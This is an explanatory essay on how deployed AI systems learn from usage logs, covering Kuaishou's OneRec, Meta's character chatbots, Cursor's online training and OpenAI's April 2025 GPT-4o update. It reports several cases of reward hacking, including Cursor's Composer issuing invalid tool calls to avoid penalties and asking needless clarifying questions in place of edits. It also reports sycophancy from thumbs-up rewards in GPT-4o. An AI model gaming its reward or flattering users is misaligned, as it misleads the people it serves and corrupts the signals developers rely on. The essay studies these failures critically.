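# Feedback loops from deployed AI to the values it serves

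## The loop from use to design and back

Many AI systems keep changing after release in response to how people use them. A video app or chatbot records what people click, watch, rate and type. Developers train the next version on those records, that version affects people a little differently, and their reactions become new records. This cycle is the deployment loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example from banking, well beyond consumer apps, in which a model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and any default enters the data for the next model.

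The loop matters for values because developers cannot observe what people value, only records of how they use the system. A system that learns from these records comes to serve whatever does well in them, which may differ from what people want. The system may also change what people want, and later versions then learn from people whose wants have changed.

### One pass, in a video app

The Chinese company Kuaishou runs two short-video feeds with 400 million daily users, and a program named OneRec chooses some of the videos. The company's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one full pass around the loop, with figures.

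The loop starts with logging. For each video people see, Kuaishou records its length, how long each viewer played it, and any like, comment, follow, forward or dislike. Recorded reactions like these become user signals when developers use them for training or evaluation. Some are explicit, such as a dislike, and others are implicit, such as not swiping away. Play time is the most plentiful signal because every viewing produces a figure, while few produce a comment. The OneRec team based its score on play time for that reason, and because it correlates closely with the metrics the company monitors most, total time in the app and seven-day retention.

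Next the play time becomes a score. Long videos collect more seconds whatever their merit, so the team compares each viewing only with the same person's earlier viewings of videos of similar length:

$$q=\frac{\text{number of earlier play times no longer than this one}}{\text{number of earlier play times in the same length band}}$$

If a viewer has watched 40 clips of about this length, and played 36 of them for no longer than they played this one, q is 0.9. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch by q receive +1, unless the viewer disliked them. Disliked videos receive −1. All other videos receive 0 and drop out, so a clip that someone watched for an ordinary time and quite enjoyed contributes nothing at this stage. Some systems use a simpler rule, with a number of points that someone has chosen for each action. The push-notification system in *HGenPush* (2026) gives a video two points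 for a "valid play" and one for a like, and subtracts two for a short play, five for a dislike and ten for a report.

Training then makes the model more likely to pick the +1 videos for similar viewers and less likely to pick the −1 videos. Before a wide release the company runs an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some users get the new version and others the old one. For OneRec-V2 the trial covered 5% of traffic for a week. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on the main feed and 0.741% on the other, compared with OneRec-V1. (The new version also had a new architecture, so the new score accounts for only part of the gain.)

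After release, people react to a different selection of videos, and those reactions are recorded in the next log. Kuaishou could measure this step because OneRec was by then serving a quarter of all traffic. The engineers trained one version only on reactions to an older recommender's choices, and another on a mix that included reactions to OneRec's own choices, with about the same number of samples. On the main feed, compared with OneRec-V1, comments fell 5.0% and video views fell 0.9% with the first version, while they rose 6.4% and 0.7% with the second. The team interprets this as self-improvement, which is partly fair, because a recommender learns more from reactions to its own choices than from reactions to another program's. But the training data now describe how people behave when OneRec chooses their videos.

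When OneRec-V2 handled every request for a test group, views of "cold-start" videos, uploads with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main feed and 36.7% on the other. The team called this a critical challenge. Fewer views leave fewer records of these videos, so the next version will presumably have less reason to recommend them. These figures don't show whether anyone's tastes changed, since people can watch differently just because they are offered different videos.

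### The machine-learning terms

Most of the vocabulary for this process comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. The number is the reward. The rule for choosing actions is the policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts out switching at random and ends up heating cold rooms. Formally, the learner looks for the policy π that maximizes

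$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward, T the number of steps, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical video app to show the appeal of reinforcement learning. The state is the viewing history and the action is the next video. The designers only have to choose a reward, without defining what makes a recommendation good. Total watch time is the natural candidate.

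Watch time is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something people value that can't be measured directly. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on YouTube's short videos, explain in *Mend the Measurement Gap* why the two are only loosely connected. People can watch for a long time because they enjoy a video or just passively, and they can stop early because they dislike it or are quickly satisfied. Raw watch time also favors long videos, and the obvious correction, using the share of the video watched, favors short ones. Their method infers a hidden preference from many signals at once, and in an A/B test it raised what they call a primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%. This is evidence that better measurement is possible, although the enjoyment metric is also a proxy.

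Chatbots raise a further difficulty because no sensor can measure whether an answer was good. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps in Lambert's account. They first train a language model, a program that produces text, to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of several answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Other systems use reward models too. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first OneRec, which got its reward from a network that combined clicks, likes, long views and other reactions into one "preference score".

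The thermostat's action changes the room, and the formula accounts for that change. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the answer to one prompt doesn't affect the next. (Lambert notes that developers can model longer conversations, though the single exchange is the usual case.) The calculation therefore leaves out any effect an answer has on the person who reads it, and that effect comes back only later, through the logs.

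### Control, behavior and exogenous feedback

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of feedback as the basis for a form of documentation that tracks released systems.

In control feedback, what a system observes affects what it does. A chatbot produces its next words from the conversation so far, and the user's reply becomes part of the conversation it responds to next. The rule it uses to produce those words stays the same throughout.

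In behavior feedback, data changes the policy, which is the rule the system follows. For example, users rate a chatbot's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, developers train on the ratings, and the next month the chatbot answers the same message differently. Meta designed its BlenderBot 3 chatbot, released in August 2022, so that users could mark a reply as biased, inappropriate or lacking context, and it intended to use the marks in later updates. Gilbert and colleagues count both systems that update themselves and systems that engineers retrain. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which people and algorithms change each other "without further involvement from engineers". That definition suits a ranking algorithm that reacts to votes within minutes. The wider one is more useful here because the narrower one would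 exclude most of what happens to chatbots, whose makers choose when to retrain and what to release.

Exogenous feedback is change that a deployed system causes in the surrounding society or domain and that lies outside the system's formal specification. For chatbots, Gilbert and colleagues point to effects already visible in web search, content recommendation and various kinds of writing. In an example from their white paper, recommendations may give YouTube creators a reason to make attention-grabbing material, including outrage and conspiracy, even though the recommender's code does not refer to what creators will make in the future.

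In machine learning, distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use no longer resemble the data it learned from, whatever the cause. Exogenous feedback also specifies the cause, which is the system's own interactions with its surroundings. The remedy depends on the cause. If a hospital's patients are getting older, retraining its triage model on recent patients helps, because the model doesn't affect how old they are. But if the model has changed which patients come in, a retrained model may change that again.

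Both hospital examples come from Fybish and Susnjak, who follow a usage in which "exogenous" shifts are those the model did *not* cause, such as aging, and "endogenous" shifts are those it did. From here on, "exogenous" has the opposite sense, as it does in the term "exogenous feedback."

The boundary between the types is also less firm than the names suggest, because it depends on what the designers wrote into the specification. Gilbert and colleagues, describing a chatbot in the language of reinforcement learning, treat the user's replies as part of the environment that the system acts on. Standard RLHF leaves out even the user's next message. Whether a user's growing taste for flattery falls inside the specification could therefore vary from one design to another. In principle, a system that observed enough and planned far enough ahead could account for such changes in its optimization,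 though Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice. It would not clearly be an improvement either, since a system that can plan around changes in people can also plan to cause them.

### Two routes by which the served values move

A system's objective is what its developers train or select it to increase, whatever they say it is for. At Kuaishou, the objective includes the play-time score, which developers train the system to increase, and time in the app, which they use to choose between versions in A/B tests.

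A model's training objective can move away from people's values even when those values stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became markedly more sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this to the combined changes, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28, too soon for many people's values to have changed.

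The objective can also change because people change, even if its formula stays the same. Matias and Wright give the example of a phone's predictive keyboard. The keyboard suggests words, the writer accepts some of them, and the software adapts to the resulting messages, which are less creative than they would otherwise have been. Its task is still to predict this person's next word, but it can get better at this partly because the person has become easier to predict.

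The people who judge AI output are open to the same influence. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites work by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which users' standards change as they interact with a model's outputs. If such users supply the preference data, even a perfectly accurate reward model will track standards that keep changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on earlier research on recommenders to warn that a system can gain by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It also warns of the opposite risk, that assistants which keep serving a person's past preferences may hold back changes that would otherwise have happened.

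Usage logs alone seldom show how a feedback loop is changing a system or its users. When people spend more time in an app, they may like the service more, time spent may no longer reflect what they like, or their tastes may have changed. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the loop, such as surveys or a comparison group that did not use the system.

### Three meanings of "value drift"

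Researchers use "value drift" and its near-synonyms for different things. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) use it for changes in the values a language model expresses during the training that follows its initial learning from text. They found that different training algorithms led to different values even with the same preference data. So a model's expressed values can shift without a feedback loop, and such a shift is poor evidence that users' values or company goals have changed.

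A second meaning concerns the objective a company pursues. OneRec switched from the combined preference score to the play-time score within months. When the team tested both rewards on the new model, the preference score raised comments on the main feed by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.269%, while the play-time score raised them by 0.9% and 0.299%. The version in the main A/B test used play time alone. The engineers chose it because the model could exploit the old reward, which also took a lot of computation, and because a single source kept the system simple. They also expected direct feedback to match users' preferences better. Still, the choice gave up most of the gain in comments for a very small additional gain in time spent, and no viewer took part in it.

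Human values also drift. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* covers cultural and generational change and abrupt shifts in people's circumstances, much of which would happen without AI. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) is about individuals who use AI repeatedly. It defines cognitive drift as gradual, systematic change in beliefs, confidence thresholds, interpretive frames and perceptions of reality, and behavioral drift as the corresponding change in how people judge, decide and deal with others. Its example is a person who begins by exploring arguments with an AI system and ends up posting AI-supported political claims without checking them.

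This section covers drift in the objectives companies pursue, drift in human values, and how each affects the other. Value drift here means that the values a system serves gradually shift, without anyone deciding they should, away from those the people concerned would endorse on reflection. The definition refers to what people would endorse because they also change their minds for good reasons, and telling such changes from drift requires separate tests. A company's choice of reward determines which videos or answers people see. These affect people's habits and standards, and the effects reach the company as data about what people want.

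## How records of use become training signals

Developers discard most records of use before any model learns from them, and each stage of selection keeps some people's behavior and loses other people's. The usual stages are logging, filtering, sampling, labeling, reward modeling, training, testing and release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeated these stages for 15 generations of one chat model. The model plays characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built it from Llama 3.1, its own general-purpose language model, tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and released eight more by the following spring. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people chat with the characters.

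### Logging

A company can train on a conversation only if its terms allow it, and for personal accounts they usually do. As of late September 2026, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all trained on people's conversations by default, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026). Meta's rules differed by country, and people in the EU had a right to object. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) likewise found that most major chatbots are trained on consumer conversations unless the user opts out.

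According to OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for Business, Enterprise, Edu and the developer API. The material OpenAI may use includes prompts, the model's replies, images and files. So by default, OpenAI may train on a question about a contract that someone asks ChatGPT from a free account, but not if an employee asks it through a company account.

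Anthropic moved towards the common practice in 2025. ABC News' *Don't want chatbots using your conversations for AI training* explained that, under its earlier rules, the company did not train on people's requests by default but treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use that response. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new rules, which exclude commercial services, as a choice for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That description fits the policy better, since Anthropic can now train on conversations unless the user disables the setting.

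Companies still differ considerably in how they handle user data. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six chatbots and found no industry standard and, in some cases, no meaningful way to opt out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Google will train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search. By contrast, Apple handles many requests on the device and says that its servers use the rest only to answer them. Where an opt-out exists, it generally covers only future conversations, and Begeek notes that it does not erase what a person has already shared.

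### Filtering and sampling

Meta's characters drew far more traffic than the team could use. Nie and colleagues first removed conversations that raised privacy or safety concerns. This is hard to object to, but it gives the people who had those conversations less influence on the model. A program then converted each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and dropped prompts that were very close to others. This pruning saves effort and gives unusual requests a better chance of being selected. It also hides how common a request is, because a thousand people who ask nearly the same thing no longer count a thousand times.

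The team then applied quotas to the remaining samples. At least 10% had to be the first exchange of a conversation, because first impressions matter to the product. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, which shifts influence from the fans of a few popular characters to everyone else. The team also balanced language, region, conversation length and what the user was trying to do, sometimes to match real traffic and sometimes to meet its own targets.

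One criterion prioritized prompts that the model had understood and answered well, on the grounds that these give clearer training signals. Used alone, it would reduce the influence of people the model serves badly. For a time, these people included Hindi speakers. The model often answered them in English, and the reward model, which was supposed to catch bad replies, favored English replies to Hindi prompts. After the team collected extra comparisons to correct this, the failure rate on a set of difficult test cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

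### Labels from annotators, reactions and complaints

Paid annotators provided most of the judgments that trained Meta's characters. An annotator saw the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. Annotators also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Some of the conversations came from real users, but those users did not help decide which reply was better.

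The annotators often disagreed. In one experiment, three of them judged every pair of replies, and the team trained reward models on the results. Training improved accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points when predicting a single annotator's choice, and by about four to six points on pairs where all three agreed. Nie and colleagues conclude that unanimous pairs make the better test because single judgments contain too much noise. But people can also disagree because they like different things, and a test restricted to unanimous pairs cannot measure how well a model serves them in those cases.

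Labels can also come directly from users, if enough of them react. Users of Meta AI, a general chatbot, can mark a reply with a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies receive one. The hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI. To have enough positive cases to learn from, the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of a million training examples. A model trained on these examples sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly.

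*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Far more users express their opinions within the conversation, by complaining, correcting the model or rephrasing the question, and *DRIFT* builds on these reactions. In WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 conversations with ChatGPT, 12% of conversations contain signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction.

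Another model, GPT-4, assigned the labels behind these percentages, using criteria it had derived from conversations in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The few people who click therefore influence what counts as satisfaction for everyone else. Most conversations are labeled neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, and someone who gets a bad answer and leaves without saying so may not be counted as dissatisfied.

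DRIFT takes a reply that a user complained about and treats it as the worse half of a pair. The current model is then shown the complaint and writes a new reply, which becomes the better half. Training raises the probability of the new reply relative to the old one, and the next round repeats the process with fresh replies. With about 4,000 examples and two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.1 on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. SPIN, an existing method that trains the model to imitate replies that satisfied users, reduced the score to 37.9 with a similar amount of data.

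This is decent evidence that complaints carry useful information, but weaker evidence that the people who complained would be happier, since none of them saw the new replies. The method assumes that a revised reply is usually better than the one the user disliked.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Meta's main reward model learned from the annotators' choices through the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard formula for converting comparisons into scores:

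$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the conversation so far and the character's instructions, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the rejected reply, and r is the score the model gives to each reply. σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the annotator prefers y_c. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the losses small.

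The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same conversation. Adding five points to every reply's score in one conversation would not change the loss, so nothing in training makes scores from different conversations comparable. This caused a problem when Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts to train on. They first selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, but the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations as a class, and role-play and romantic prompts got four times their proper share. The team then selected prompts whose replies varied widely in score, which avoids comparing different conversations.

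The scores, which were meant to measure what people find engaging, also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the late-December batch of live chats with 54.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A new reward model whose training data included the December batch reached 66.9%. The team had kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant and attributes the poor predictions to how much live conversation changes.

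Meta trained a second set of models to predict what users themselves would do. One estimated whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and others predicted a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart or written feedback. Most used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}}=-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y))+(1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

where s is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it didn't, and u is the model's score for the reply. Unlike the annotators' data, these records contain no comparison. The user saw one reply and reacted or did not, so the record can't show whether another reply would have pleased that user more.

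### Training on replies no user has seen

With the reward model ready, the team returned to the logged prompts and applied rejection sampling. For each prompt, a suitable model from a pool of candidates writes several new replies. The reward model scores them all, and the best one enters the training set if its score reaches a fixed threshold:

$$\text{keep } (x,y_{j^*}) \text{ if } r(x,y_{j^*})\ge\tau,\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j r(x,y_j)$$

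The next version of the chat model learns to imitate the replies that reach the threshold. Its training data includes the user's prompt and the conversation leading up to it, but not the reply the user received or any reaction to it, which serve only as data for the models that predict reactions. Prompts are dropped at this stage if no candidate reply reaches the threshold, and some of them presumably come from the people whom all the available models serve worst. Since scores from different conversations aren't comparable, a single threshold could also exclude more of one kind of conversation than another for reasons unrelated to quality.

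After this imitation stage and some smaller corrections, the team used reinforcement learning on logged conversations, with scores from the annotator-based reward model. In an A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth (both defined below) than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Such results give companies a reason to shorten the time between logging conversations and training on them. But people who stopped using the product after an earlier version have no recent prompts, so a preference for recent data also favors those who stayed.

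Logged conversations also contain the model's past habits. The team tried to reduce emojis by deleting them from the reward model's input, so that it could not reward them. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation it is given, and the earlier turns were full of emojis. The team therefore began to clean the prompts as well.

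### Testing and release

A new version had to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, before Meta deployed it. The team also ran an A/B test for each update, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over a week. The first of its two main measures, engagement breadth, is the average share of days on which people took part:

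$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d}$$

Y is 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise, D is the set of days, and n is the number of users in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

S is a user's total activity over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and A is 1 if that total is above zero. The "lift" of a new version is the percentage by which its group exceeds the control group.

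Depth is averaged over active users only, so it can rise when use falls. Suppose three people send 20, 10 and 1 messages, for a depth of 10.3. If the third person stops using the product, depth rises 45% to 15, even though total messages fall. Breadth would fall too, so a reader needs both figures.

Nie and colleagues' results for the eight versions after launch are below. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. The team calculated it separately for prompts from users and from its internal testers.

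| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
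| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, with the largest lifts being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. That count is slightly generous, because V8's breadth was a little below the control group's, though within the margin of error. Not all the gains came from learning what users like. V9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9's whole lift.

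V12 was the clear failure. The reward model preferred its replies for 70.7% of user prompts, the highest win rate of any version, but depth fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, its win rate was only 43.7%. The team attributes the failure to overfitting, saying the chat model had learned to write replies that scored well where the reward model's judgments were unreliable. The team then set a ceiling of 65% for win rates, with 60% as the ideal.

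The table doesn't support that ceiling well. V11 and V14 exceeded it on user traffic, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and they were among the most successful versions. V14 came after the rule, though the report lists it among the versions that complied. V12 differs more clearly in the gap between its two win rates, which is 27 points, while no other version's exceeds 11. The team also watches for such gaps, which look like the better warning sign, although a single failure is weak evidence for any rule.

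### Why Meta did not reward user reactions directly

After V12, the team used the models of user reactions only to help rank replies in rejection sampling. It kept them out of reinforcement learning because it considered them too vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Nie and colleagues give four biases as reasons for this judgment.

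The timing of feedback causes the first problem. People often ignore a useful clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the final answer, so a model trained on those clicks favors long answers over questions. People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to favor pleasantries and flattery. The team connects this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data on heart reactions, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

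The other two biases arise because users' reactions depend on more than the reply. The proportion of positive clicks varies greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict clicks fairly well from the type of conversation, without assessing the reply. Users who were already pleased or annoyed also tend to stay that way, so the model learns to rely on the mood of the earlier turns when it should be assessing the latest one.

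Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* takes nearly the opposite view. The company switched from a learned reward model to play time partly to avoid reward hacking. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kuaishou's score comes from videos that people have watched, while Meta would have used a classifier to predict how people would react to replies that nobody had seen. A chat model can exploit that classifier's mistakes. Direct feedback also lets training draw on many more people. With its reward model, Kuaishou could generate and score fresh recommendations for only 1% of users. But direct feedback requires a system that already serves a large public, and it still allows other kinds of reward hacking.

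### Training every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on direct feedback much faster than Meta did. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

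$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training leads the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The method requires reactions to the current version's suggestions. Cursor could release a version and collect the data for the next step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that, for the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. However, when the model shows nothing, the log doesn't record whether the programmer would have liked a suggestion.

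Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger edits and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' work with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs automated tests on it before release. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

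Meta released its versions after launch 19 to 41 days apart, which left time for a week-long trial of each. A five-hour cycle is too short for that, so the automated tests and continuous monitoring have to catch most problems, and at least two arose.

The first involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples received no reward, while failed tasks received a negative one. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The same incentive makes Tab stay silent, but here it was unintended. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative.

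The second was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful because programmers often give ambiguous instructions, but the reward never made asking more of them a disadvantage. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not seen the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, and neither signal reliably measured whether a question was worth asking.

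Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real programmers with work to do will object, and each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. The argument has some merit, but Cursor found the clarifying questions through its own monitoring of the edit rate. The argument also assumes that users can recognize a bad result. Programmers often can, because code that doesn't work eventually fails. Someone seeking advice or company from a chatbot has no comparable test, and may reward a reply that is pleasant but wrong.

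## What systems learn when user approval is the reward

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they clicked. Whether the answer helped them often depends on what happens after they act on it, for example by buying a television or sending a message. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a user's utility as the total reward from everything that follows a conversation. An immediate rating can't measure this, because it reflects what the user expects to happen, and the answer itself influences that expectation. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by improving users' outcomes or by making users too optimistic about them.

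### A worked example

Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a relative's restaurant, and the correct answer is that they would probably lose the money. The chatbot says so 80% of the time and praises the plan the other 20%. Among people who rate the response they get, the correct answer receives a thumbs-up 60% of the time and the praise receives one 80% of the time.

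Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what training does to such proportions. If training maximizes a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the old model, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where π is the probability of answer y to prompt x, β is how hard training pushes towards the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the reward be the thumbs-up rate and let β be 5. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of praise by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7.

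| | Correct answer | Praise | Average thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| After one round | 60% | 40% | 68% |
| After two rounds | 35% | 65% | 73% |

Approval rises by nine points while the share of correct answers falls by more than half. A smaller β would slow the change but not reverse it.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training that optimizes weakly for reward makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Stronger optimization can have the same effect even when agreeing answers earn less on average, if a few of them score extremely high. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

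### How often approval favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet this condition, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others.

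They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that repeats it. Paid annotators usually judge replies to someone else's prompt, whereas thumbs-up clicks in a chat app come from the person who asked. The study did not test this conjecture, but it is a reason to trust users' clicks less than annotators' labels.

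Sycophancy has sources other than user approval, and approval may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models after each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this final stage. Earlier evidence was mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one team had found sycophancy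 in models with no training beyond the initial learning from text, but a later check of OpenAI's models did not reproduce this.

These results are a good reason not to blame every flattering answer on user feedback. They are weaker evidence about a company that keeps training on live ratings, because the three open models learned from preference datasets assembled in advance. Approval can also influence a model during the imitation stage. Meta's chat characters, for example, learned to imitate replies that a reward model had picked.

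### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a major product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Within days, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

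OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals affect the result. Besides the reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the update included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary signal that had restrained sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the clicks probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

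Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly "off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had no release test for sycophancy. It went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

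The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI uses these tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it judged the new model partly by the same reaction that the new reward had trained the model to produce.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, early usage and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. These signals included user feedback, which had earlier helped to get the update released. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

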